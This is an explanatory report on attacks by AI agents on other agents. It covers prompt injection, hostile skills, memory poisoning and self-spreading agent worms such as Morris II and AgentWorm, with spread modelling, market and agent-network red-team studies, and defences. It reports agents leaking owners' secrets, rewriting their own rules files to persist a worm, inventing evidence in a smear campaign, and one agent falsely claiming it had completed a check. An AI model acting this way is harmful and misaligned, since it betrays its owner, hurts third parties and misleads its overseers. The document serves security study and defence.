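# Attacks by AI agents on other AI agents: demonstrations and real incidents, 2024–2026

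## What counts as an attack by one agent on another

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or accounts so that it can act as well as answer, for example by booking a flight with a browser and a payment card. An agent-to-agent attack uses one agent, or an account that appears to be one, to make a second agent act against the person it works for. Researchers have built such attacks in laboratories since 2024. Since early 2026, people have also been able to look for them on public websites, where large numbers of privately owned agents now read and answer each other's posts.

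### Prompt injection, skills and memory

A language model receives its owner's request, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages the agent opens and the output of its tools as a single stream of text. It has to work out from wording and position which parts are instructions. Developers separate the parts with markers and train models to give the owner's words more weight than a stranger's, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

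Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also counts text that simply distracts the model from its task. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives an everyday example with only one agent. An owner asks the agent to research a topic and draft a social media post, one of the search results contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads a secret from the owner's machine and publishes it in the draft. If the same hidden text came in a message from another agent, this would be an agent-to-agent attack, which is why Tran thinks the risk is built into any network where each agent's output is another agent's input.

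How much an attacker gains depends on what the agent can reach. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. One injected instruction can be enough to make such an agent fetch a secret and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents that particular theft, though an agent that can run commands might still delete files.

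Attackers can also reach an agent through a skill, a shareable package of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a task. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes the usual form as a zip file with a text document and optional scripts. A hostile skill has an advantage over a hostile forum post, which has to get a model to obey a stranger, because the owner installed the skill for the agent to follow. Its scripts can also do damage as ordinary software even if the model doesn't follow the written instructions. Tran mentions that researchers have found malware in hundreds of skills.

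An agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. According to *Memory*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, the most widely discussed agent of this type, the agent keeps its memory in plain text files on the owner's disk and reads the logs for that day and the day before at the start of a session. A sentence it saved from a stranger's post on Monday can therefore come back on Tuesday, possibly with no sign of where it came from. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, quotes a warning from the vendor Palo Alto Networks that fragments that look harmless one by one could enter memory separately and later combine into an instruction. Ma's article gives no instance of this happening.

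### OpenClaw, Moltbook and ClawHub

Most of the evidence from outside laboratories comes from three connected systems.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that its owner runs on their own computer and talks to through a messaging app. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. It was later renamed Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, so sources from that winter use several names for the same software. It relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT for reasoning, and supplies the tools, schedule and memory itself. Ma writes that it can manage calendars, browse the web, shop, and handle files, email and WhatsApp messages. Willison points to an owner whose agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a page from mid-January, states that the agent can run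 arbitrary commands on the owner's machine and that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. Whoever takes control of such an agent gets the permissions that the owner gave it.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum whose rules allow only agents to post, while humans can watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. Two days after the launch, its front page showed about 33,000 agents. Roughly two weeks after the launch, according to Tran, it had more than 1.5 million registered accounts. To join, an owner sends their agent a link to a skill. The agent reads the skill, registers an account, receives a key that identifies it from then on, and gives the owner a link to "claim" the agent by posting on X.

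The same skill also has the agent return to Moltbook regularly. It uses OpenClaw's heartbeat, a scheduled check-in that wakes the model to see whether anything needs attention. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes (an hour with some Anthropic log-ins), and the owner can keep a short checklist for the model to work through. Moltbook's skill has the agent add an item to that checklist. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent is to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follow it, which leads it to the latest posts. The four-hour interval is in the copy of the skill on ClawHub's *Moltbook* page; another copy on ClawHub has 30 minutes instead. A hostile post can spread from one agent to the next only as fast as agents read it, and an agent makes at most six visits a day on the four-hour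 schedule, compared with up to 48 on the 30-minute one.

Willison pointed out that the check-in also lets whoever controls Moltbook's website, whether the owner or an intruder, change the file and so change what every visiting agent does. ClawHub's scanner flagged the same risk and rated the skill suspicious, though its report described the skill as plausibly a normal client for a social network. An attack by that route would come from a website rather than another agent, so it falls outside this report's subject, even though it would harm the same agents. In a later version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, recurring checks run only if someone has set them up as separate scheduled jobs, so a result from February 2026 may not hold for an agent installed today.

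ClawHub, the third system, is the public repository from which OpenClaw users install skills. It was in use by 30 January 2026, when Willison wrote that people were sharing thousands of skills there. According to OpenClaw's documentation page, *ClawHub*, anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub may publish skills. Automated scanners check uploads, and the site hides a skill once more than three different users have reported it. These rules slow down careless attackers, but anyone willing to wait a week can meet the account-age requirement.

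All three are unusually easy to study because anyone can read OpenClaw's code, download Moltbook's posts and open the text of a skill on ClawHub. It is much harder to see what an agent did after it read a post, because that record is mostly on the owner's machine. The public evidence therefore includes much more about what attackers published than about its effects.

### Setting, sender and outcome stage

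Agent-to-agent attacks reported under similar headlines can differ greatly in setting, in sender, and in how far the attack got.

An attack can take place in a test environment, on a live system targeted by a researcher, or on a live system targeted by a hostile attacker. In a test environment, the researcher chooses the victim's model, its permissions and what it reads, so a success shows that the mechanism works under those conditions. A researcher who attacks a live product, usually with their own accounts, shows that the vulnerability exists in something people use. Neither result shows whether anyone has exploited it maliciously. Hostile incidents do show this, but they weren't designed as experiments, and the records tend to be incomplete.

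The sender is often the hardest thing to establish. There are four possibilities:

- a person posing as an agent;
- an agent that carries out a person's orders;
- an agent that has a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, including the attack;
- a misled agent acting as a relay, that is, one that passes an attacker's instruction to a second agent without being the final target.

An account name on Moltbook doesn't reliably show whether an agent or a person wrote a post. The joining instructions are ordinary web commands, which a person with a key can also type. The site's claim procedure was supposed to allow one agent per X account, but Tran reports that data found by the security firm Wiz tied about 1.5 million agent accounts to only 17,000 people, or about 88 each. The same exposed database contained the keys to those accounts, so an outsider could have posted as somebody else's agent.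 Tran concludes that any given "agent" might be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a human or simply a human. A hostile post on Moltbook is therefore only weak evidence of an attack by an agent, even though it is good evidence that someone wanted to manipulate agents.

The outcome stage records how far an attack got: it was posted, it was read, it was acted on, it caused harm, or the victim passed it on.

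Suppose an account on Moltbook publishes a tip on how to cut the cost of running a model. Below the tip are instructions for any agent that reads it to reply with the key its owner uses for a paid service, and then to repost the tip. The attack has now been *posted*. Anyone who downloads the site's content can count it, but the attack goes no further if no agent ever opens the post.

That afternoon, an agent belonging to a woman called Ines makes its periodic check-in. The sample command in Moltbook's instructions requests 25 posts at a time, and the tip is among them, so her agent has now *read* it. Public data rarely shows that an agent has read a post. If another agent replies making fun of the request, that proves it read the post and declined, which is a different result.

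Ines's agent *acts on* the instruction by opening the file where she keeps the key and writing a reply that contains the key. Moltbook's skill includes an instruction to refuse requests to send a Moltbook key elsewhere, but this key belongs to another service, and the warning is only more text in the same stream as the attack. An agent that merely followed an instruction in the post to upvote it would also have acted on the instruction, but without harming its owner.

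*Harm* occurs when someone copies the key from the public reply and runs up charges on Ines's account. If she had cancelled the key the week before, the agent would have behaved just as badly, but she would have lost nothing. Showing that harm occurred requires evidence from the victim's side, such as a bill or a statement from the company that issued the key.

Finally, the agent *passes on* the attack by reposting the tip, which other agents find at their own check-ins. Researchers call an injected instruction that spreads from agent to agent in this way an agent worm. Moltbook's published limits of one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day restrict how fast one captured agent can spread it. The last two stages can happen in either order, or one can happen without the other. For example, an agent could repost the tip without sharing the key, and the attack would then spread without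 having hurt anyone yet.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define success differently. The rate is the share of attempts in which the victim did what the attacker wanted, which may be repeating a phrase in one study and transferring money in another. The rate for repeating a phrase can reach 90 per cent in a setting where the rate for transferring money would be close to zero. A count of hostile posts, however large, shows only attempted attacks unless other evidence shows that agents read the posts and obeyed them.

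### A broad and a narrow definition

People also disagree about what counts as an agent-to-agent attack. A broad definition includes any hostile content that reaches an agent through another agent, or through an account presented as one. Tran uses the term in roughly this way. She writes of agents steering other agents, but the operator in her scenarios is generally a person running a fleet of agents. Under a narrow definition, the attacker must be an autonomous agent that chose to attack, or at least worked out for itself how to do it.

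| Sender | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person posing as an agent | Counts | Does not count |
| Agent carrying out a person's orders | Counts | Depends on how much the agent decided |
| Agent choosing its own steps | Counts | Counts |
| Misled agent acting as relay | Counts | Counts only if an autonomous agent started the attack |

The broad reading suits anyone who has to defend an agent. Ines loses the same money whether a teenager or a program wrote the tip, and her agent can't reliably tell the difference. This reading also fits the evidence better, because a post can be shown to be hostile even when its author is unknown. Its drawback is that it includes a good deal of ordinary fraud that happens to target agents. A person who writes a trap for agents and publishes it under an agent's name is doing much the same thing as a spammer, and classing this as an attack by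 an AI agent overstates how much the agent did on its own initiative.

The narrow reading singles out a separate concern, that agents might begin to manipulate one another without a human attacker behind each attempt. If that happened, the number of attacks would no longer depend on how many people wanted to carry them out, and it would be harder to say who was responsible. But applying the narrow reading requires evidence that is seldom public, such as the sending agent's logs or its owner's instructions. Some cases are also hard to classify. Almost every agent works at some person's request, but an order to "promote this token" leaves far more to the agent than an order to post a particular paragraph.

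Skills are hard to classify under either definition. A person who uploads a malicious skill to ClawHub attacks agents directly, much like someone who plants a malicious web page, and no second agent need be involved. If another agent then recommends that skill in a post and the reader installs it, the attack has gone through an agent, at least under the broad definition.

Whether AI agents have already attacked other AI agents outside the laboratory therefore depends on which of the two definitions one uses and how much one can find out about the sender in each case.

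## Self-spreading attacks built in the laboratory

An attacker starts an agent worm by sending one message, and the agents it infects then send the messages that spread it further. Most of what researchers know about such worms comes from four laboratory studies. Two from 2024 cover email assistants and small teams of cooperating agents, and two from 2026 cover OpenClaw and similar software.

### How an agent worm works

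A worm needs four things from a victim: entry, persistence, a payload and onward transmission.

Entry is ordinary prompt injection, through an email, a web page, a chat message or a skill.

A worm persists if its instructions outlast the session. A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the worm's text must be stored somewhere the agent will read it again, such as a mail archive, a memory file, a scheduled checklist or the agent's startup instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that begin with prompt injection, includes a worm called AgentHopper that used shared code repositories both to persist and to spread between AI coding assistants.

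The payload is whatever the attacker wants done on each machine, for example stealing contacts or running up a bill.

The hard part of a self-spreading attack is getting each agent to pass it on. The agent has to reproduce the instruction well enough that it works on the next agent, and send it where another agent will read it. A conventional computer worm copies itself exactly, but a language model repeating a page of text may shorten it or soften the wording, and after a few copies the text may no longer persuade any agent. The attacker can get around this by having the agents pass on a web link or the name of a skill, which leaves little text to garble.

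Other worms instead use a language model to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that its developers ran in a contained virtual network. It attacked the machines themselves and didn't need an agent to obey a message.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented what they called the first worm aimed at networks of AI applications. They named it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

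Its main target was an email assistant that drafts replies automatically. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the owner's stored mail for the messages most relevant to a new email and gives them to the model along with that email. It also stores every email it receives, so the attacker only has to send one. The hostile email stays in the archive until somebody else writes and the search selects it. The model then reads it together with the owner's other mail and writes a reply that contains private details and a copy of the hostile text. The reply goes into the recipient's archive, where the process can start again.

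The researchers tested this on 50 real emails from one author's account, using GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They ran 25 incoming emails at ten settings, from 5 to 50 stored messages per reply, for a total of 250 queries. They counted the attack as spreading only if the search retrieved the hostile email and the reply contained an exact copy of the injected text and at least one private item.

When the assistant retrieved more messages, the search was more likely to select the hostile email, but Gemini was less likely to copy its text and leak data. With 5 to 10 messages, both models copied the text and leaked data every time, but the search selected the hostile email for only 5 to 10 per cent of incoming mail, so the worm spread once in every 10 to 20 emails. With 20 to 30 messages, Gemini copied and leaked in 40 to 80 per cent of cases, but the search selected the hostile email much more often,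 and the worm spread once in every two to five emails. Above 35 messages, Gemini copied the text in 30 per cent of cases or fewer, and the worm spread about once in every ten emails.

Cohen and colleagues also built a version that hid the instruction in an image attachment. This version made the email program forward the image without waiting for another message to arrive.

A revised version of *Here Comes The AI Worm* used emails from the public Enron archive and reported one newly infected assistant for every five emails the model generated. It also introduced a filter that compares the model's input with its output, since a worm that copies itself makes the two look alike. The filter caught all the test worms and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages. It would probably be less effective against a worm that passes on only a link.

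*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model released after the original experiments, and found that it still worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the attack needs no click from the recipient but does require an application that automatically stores, retrieves and processes strangers' mail. The paper treats Morris II only as evidence that such an attack is feasible, since nobody had observed it on public email systems.

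### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies agents that work as a team inside one application. One agent reads a document, another queries a database, another writes code, and each passes its output to the next. Only the first agent handles material from outside, so a developer might expect the others to be safe.

The infection passes from one agent to the next, along with a shared note that each agent can add to. In the data theft scenario, the database agent puts confidential records into the note, and the coding agent writes the code that sends them to the attacker.

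Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests, each paired in turn with a scam, a malware link and manipulated content, for 360 combinations. An attack counted as successful if the last agent delivered the attacker's message to the user without revealing the infection text. The test for data theft was stricter and required at least three agents with different roles to carry out their steps.

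Where every agent could see the whole conversation, self-copying raised the success rate of scam, malware and manipulation attacks by about 14 per cent for GPT-4o and roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5, compared with a plain injection. For data theft through longer chains, the plain version did slightly better, presumably because having to copy the prompt gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. Where agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the success rate of self-copying attacks fell by about a fifth, while the plain version rarely got past the second agent. Restricting what agents see therefore blocks plain injections but only modestly weakens self-copying ones.

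Lee and Tiwari also write that GPT-4o ignored 66 per cent of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9 per cent, but elsewhere they describe GPT-3.5 as the more resistant model. The percentages come from a breakdown of failed attacks, so they probably show why attacks failed, not how often. Attacks on GPT-3.5 often failed because the model garbled the instruction or did nothing, so a weak model can be bad at spreading an attack because it is bad at following instructions.

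A second experiment put 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs. One agent started with the infection, which reached everyone in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, and in a town of 20 after 6.3. The spread depended on agents recalling the infection text. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them, and the infection text normally scored about 2 out of 10. The researchers added a line that raised the score to 10. Without that line, the infection died out after three turns. They had also set up the town so that the infection overrode the agents' original instructions. The experiment is therefore a better test of how memory and contact between agents affect the spread than of whether an agent would follow instructions from another agent.

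Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone lowered the success rate by only 5 per cent. It stopped every attack when combined with a special symbol that marks text from other agents, and cut the success rate to 3 per cent when combined with a written warning. However, the attacks were written by hand, and Lee and Tiwari had already found a way round the symbol when developers use it alone. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers a wider set of attacks, with 14 types of injection against a six-agent system. At first 31.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and 4.2 per cent did after four changes to the system's design.

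### AgentWorm on OpenClaw

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw from March 2026, software that people actually use. Some other papers call the worm by its earlier name, ClawWorm.

OpenClaw loads several text files at the start of each session, including one with the agent's operating rules, which the agent can edit. AgentWorm gets the agent to add to that file a task to run at start-up and a rule to include the worm in its messages to group chats. The agent then treats both as its own standing instructions.

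A captured agent could approach the next one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill, or sending the text directly in chat. The researchers paired each of these three routes with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from a website. They tried all nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, a captured agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and could start again twice if it failed.

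A trial succeeded only if it passed three checks. The worm's text had to be in the victim's rules file, the payload had to run after a restart, and the victim had to include the worm in its answer to a harmless question in a new chat. Overall, 63 per cent of trials passed all three. Zhang and colleagues report these rates for each model:

| Model | Saved the worm | Ran the payload | Repeated the worm | All three |
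|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

When attacks on GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super failed, it was usually at the start, because the agent declined to edit its rules file. If the agent did save the worm, the payload nearly always ran. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm about as often but blocked many of the commands after the restart. Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 resisted very little, and attacks on them failed mostly because of formatting errors in the model's output.

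Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct messages and 51 per cent for links. The difference was clearest with GLM-5, at 90 per cent for skills and 39 per cent for each of the other two routes. This fits the general advantage of hostile skills, which is that agents are supposed to follow the skills they are given. But the researchers had put the skill packages in place beforehand, so the 82 per cent does not account for the chance that ClawHub's scanners or users would have caught them.

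Average success rates were fairly close across payloads (69, 62 and 57 per cent), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that success doesn't depend on the payload. The results for individual models don't support such a strong claim. When GLM-5 received the worm by direct message, the attack succeeded in 62 per cent of trials with the information-gathering payload and 16 per cent with the one that fetched further orders.

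Retries raised the average success rate across the five models from about 46 per cent on the first attempt to 63 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 54 to 78 per cent, while GLM-5's rose by only 8 percentage points. Once the worm was in the rules file, no agent removed it in any of 90 further trials, each with five restarts.

The team then let 90 chains of infection run for up to five hops, apparently with Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 hops, and those that used a link averaged 4.1. Chains that passed on the text itself averaged 3.0, because the model paraphrased the instruction at each hop and made it vaguer and less commanding.

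An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, in 57 per cent of 60 trials. The closest comparable success rate on OpenClaw, for the same model and the skill route, is 91 per cent. Hermes's scanner blocked the original payloads every time, so the researchers rewrote them to get past it.

The researchers also tested defences. On four of the models, adding general advice to the agent's files lowered the worm's success rate from 65 to 55 per cent, and adding a specific ban on changing the rules file lowered it to 37 per cent. The model sometimes read the ban and the worm in the same file and followed the worm. Blocking shell commands stopped all the payloads, but the victims still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and repeated it in 70 per cent. An owner who checked only for damage would miss an agent that was still spreading the worm.

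Only a sandbox, a sealed-off area whose files disappear after the session, reduced the attack's success rate to zero at every stage. OpenClaw already includes this option, but none of the 82 readable public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the finding suggests that few users had enabled the sandbox.

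### A worm that crosses between frameworks

AgentWorm had to be adapted before it could infect Hermes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a worm that moved between different agent frameworks without such changes. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks and withheld their names while the developers worked on fixes.

Their method begins with a program that reads a framework's source code and lists the files through which outside text could get back to the model. It found 31 such files in the three frameworks. A second program uses language models to rewrite the worm until its meaning survives summarising and paraphrasing. This rewriting addresses the weakness that shortened AgentWorm's text-only chains.

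The most useful files for the attacker were checklists for scheduled tasks, like the one OpenClaw's heartbeat uses. The framework often puts such a checklist where a user's request would normally go. Zha and Wang rate the model's compliance as "high" for files placed there and "lower" for background instructions, but don't give percentages.

The worm completed a three-hop chain within each framework and another across frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the worm to one that could run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash both complied every time.

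That figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of trials, and 100 per cent of five attempts would be much weaker evidence than 100 per cent of 500. The paper also reports no measured times to support its statement that a worm could take over all reachable agents "within minutes". The study is good evidence that a worm can cross from one framework to another, but it can't show how often that would happen.

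Zha and Wang also propose a defence that tracks where text came from. If a file contains text from an untrusted source, the system won't show it to a model that can still take high-risk actions. An agent that has to read outside text loses the ability to take those actions, or needs approval for them, until an independent check clears it. They prove that this stops a worm from persisting and spreading, provided the system intercepts every relevant action and labels every file correctly. In their test on one framework, it blocked all the attacks. The defence would hinder agents most on a site like Moltbook, where nearly everything an agent does follows from reading a stranger's post. Sending a reply counts as high-risk under their definition, so an agent there might need approval for most of its activity.

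### The reproduction number

Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new victims each victim produces. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, R.

Let k be the number of new agents that one captured agent reaches before somebody cleans it. Let p be the chance that one such contact completes the whole cycle, so that the new agent also becomes a working source of infection. Each contact then adds p new captured agents on average, and k contacts add

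R = k × p

As long as plenty of uninfected agents remain, one infected agent leads to about R others in the next generation, R² in the one after, and Rⁿ in generation n. The outbreak can grow if R is above 1, though it may still die out early by chance. If R is below 1, it fades after infecting an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first.

With p = 0.63, the AgentWorm average, k = 1.5 gives R ≈ 0.95, and the outbreak eventually stops after infecting about 18 agents on average. With k = 2, R is 1.26, and the number of new infections per generation grows roughly tenfold over ten generations. R reaches 1, the threshold for sustained growth, at k = 1/0.63, or about 1.6 agents.

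The 63 per cent figure covers only part of the cycle, however. Each trial began with a captured agent already in conversation with its target and ended when the target repeated the worm in a reply. These trials did not check whether another agent read that reply or obeyed it. The figure can stand in for p only if k counts just the agents that read the message and take part in a conversation. The multi-hop chains did test onward infection, but under the same laboratory conditions and apparently with the most compliant model.

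In another respect, 63 per cent is too low, because it counts only trials in which the payload ran, and the worm can spread even if the payload doesn't run. The victim repeated the worm in about 73 per cent of trials, averaged over the five models. The values of p below all come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column shows the k at which R would equal 1.

| Case | p | Turning point for k |
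|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5, all three checks | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Five models, worm repeated in a reply | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Five models, all three checks | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Five models, first attempt only | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, all three checks | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Four models, strongest written warning | 0.37 | 2.7 |

Even the best of these cases needs fewer than three successful contacts per victim. Choosing a more resistant model or adding a warning therefore helps, but whether a worm could spread depends mainly on k. That number could be close to zero for an agent that only its owner talks to and very large for an agent in several busy group chats.

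None of the four studies measured k on a live network. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round of interaction, which they call conservative. They projected that a worm would keep about 95 per cent of 40,000 OpenClaw agents infected if owners cleaned 5 per cent of them in each round. If owners cleaned half, 37 to 58 per cent would stay infected, depending on the model. These results depend on the assumed contact rate, and with one contact per round and half the agents cleaned, the worm would die out.

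A worm with a fairly low p can have a high R in a simulation with enough traffic. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the Morris II work, reports that each captured assistant captured 20 more within one to three days. If one generated email in five spread the worm, as in the earlier Enron test, that would take about 100 emails per assistant. Tests of whether agents on Moltbook copy researchers' posts come closer to measuring real contact.

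### What a test bed fixes by design

None of the four studies affected other people's agents. Cohen and colleagues attacked an email program they had written, running it on virtual machines on their own laptops. Lee and Tiwari kept their injected text inside a simulation and put nothing on public websites. AgentWorm ran on a private network. Zha and Wang connected their agents to the real Slack and Telegram services but used only their own accounts and agents.

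These precautions were necessary because a released worm is difficult to recall, but they meant the researchers had to choose several conditions that an attacker would have to find.

In the AgentWorm trials, a captured agent always had a target to talk to, and the target always answered. Contact is less certain on a public forum, where a hostile post competes with thousands of others. Its author may never get a second turn with a reader, let alone the three attempts of eight turns each that the trials allowed. Other messages in the model's context could also make the hostile one less noticeable.

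The software was also much more uniform than what the public runs. Each AgentWorm trial used the same version of OpenClaw in its default setup, and the researchers knew where its rules were stored. Actual owners use different versions, models and permissions, and some will have changed relevant settings. The results from Hermes and from Zha and Wang show that variety doesn't fully prevent these attacks, though the success rate was lower with Hermes.

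The tests also had no administrators to delete infected messages or suspend the accounts that sent them, and no platform that cut off long posts. A worm that relies on one web address or one skill is especially vulnerable to moderation, because removing that page or package stops every captured agent from passing on a working copy. The routes that gave AgentWorm its longest chains may therefore be the easiest to shut down.

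The test beds had no humans who might notice an attack. An agent that suddenly recommends a configuration change to everyone in a group chat looks odd, and one person who recognises the problem can warn the rest. Zhang and colleagues accept that human intervention, busier channels and different settings would make a real outbreak slower and less successful at each hop. However, they used fixed message templates, and an attacker who kept adjusting the wording might do better. Owners who leave an agent running overnight, or who rarely read its messages, also give a worm more time to spread before anyone removes it.

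## Staged markets and staged networks of agents

In the worm studies, the researchers decided which agents talked to each other. Agents in a market or a social network choose whom to contact, compare what several strangers tell them and rely on reputations. Attackers can exploit each of these behaviors in a different way, and researchers have tested several of these attacks in their own environments.

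### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Nearly all of the team worked at Microsoft.

A customer's agent starts with a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, reads the businesses' names and descriptions, and messages the ones it chooses. Their agents answer questions and send priced proposals, and the customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying. The customer's agent doesn't have the businesses' prices at first, and the businesses' agents don't have the customer's budget.

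The researchers invented all the customers, Mexican restaurants and contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, V is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that spends $12 on a meal without the live music therefore leaves its customer $12 worse off.

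To test manipulation, the researchers put misleading text into a business's description and compared the results with those for an honest description. They tried five kinds of text:

- false credentials, such as an invented Michelin listing;
- false popularity, with made-up reviews and customer numbers;
- scare stories about food poisoning at nearby restaurants;
- a basic prompt injection that posed as a system instruction to choose this business;
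- a stronger injection that declared an emergency and claimed that competitors were closed or under investigation.

They then counted how many of three possible payments the business received. The results differed sharply by model:

| Customer's model | False credentials, reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
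| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Up to 1.6 of 3 payments, with the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially for credentials and reviews | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and reviews | Often all payments |

These counts include payments the business might have won with an honest description, so only the increase over the honest version's count represents diverted money. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, seems safe on this measure only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

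Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore one of the easiest models to win over by replying quickly, even though it was the hardest to manipulate through a description. Longer search results also hurt buyers. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. A dishonest seller might exploit this by flooding the directory with listings, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test that.

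The experiment used real commercial models and covered a whole purchase, from search to payment. But the money was imaginary, and the market had no reviews, refunds or complaints. Agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so no customer could remember being cheated by a restaurant with a fake Michelin listing. The researchers wrote the hostile text themselves, and no seller's agent decided to cheat, so these weren't attacks by agents under the narrow definition.

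### A network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes later, deliberate attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The agents had been running for weeks, and each worked for a human. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer woke them every few minutes. They could post on a forum, send private messages, vote on each other's posts, exchange currency and trade goods. The platform included a marketplace, but the main attacks targeted private data and reputations.

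In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to hand over its owner's wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' owners.

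Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1, and the attack could continue but not grow. Six successes out of six is also a small sample. An attack that works 61 per cent of the time would succeed in all six attempts about one time in twenty.

#### Borrowed reputation

Another attack, described by Microsoft, targeted an agent's reputation. The attacking agent manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false warning that the target was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few other agents to upvote the post and add invented support.

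The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of them, so the total exaggerates how widely the accusation spread. Still, dozens of agents joined in, and some made up evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been testing access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing visible on the forum connected the post to Alice.

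Once the post had a few comments, agents treated the attention it was getting as a reason to believe it. The attack needed no stolen password or self-copying text. The platform restricted some tools for agents with low scores, so a successful smear could in principle have cut off Charlie's access to those tools as well as embarrassing its owner.

#### Captured checking

The researchers also found a way to exploit agents that check suspicious requests with others. They registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required no special access. Each contacted the same victim about an invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Checking the story with either of them therefore led back to the attacker.

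Many agents complied, but some refused, and one of those wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". One agent that complied had received all three messages within eight seconds, which might have looked suspicious, but it still replied with the names of five real contacts, summaries of their private conversations, and message counts. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, much as AgentWorm's victims edited their rules files. A third reported that it had completed a check, but the system logs had no record of it.

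#### Relays that hide the source

The researchers also extracted private information without contacting the agent that held it. They told one agent that it was a new agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask the new agent about its setup. The first agent wrote a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed them all to the researchers.

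Paraphrasing had weakened AgentWorm's text-only chains but strengthened the attack here. The relay had to carry out a task rather than preserve text, and its own wording was more persuasive than the short order it had received. A filter that looks for copied text, like the one proposed against Morris II, would have found little to match.

It also hid the attacker. The victim saw only a request from a colleague, and the relay's owner didn't know that their agent was collecting anything. An operator who holds all the messages could reconstruct the chain, but this would be much harder if the first message came by email and the second through another company's chat service, because nobody would have the full record.

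#### A few protective agents

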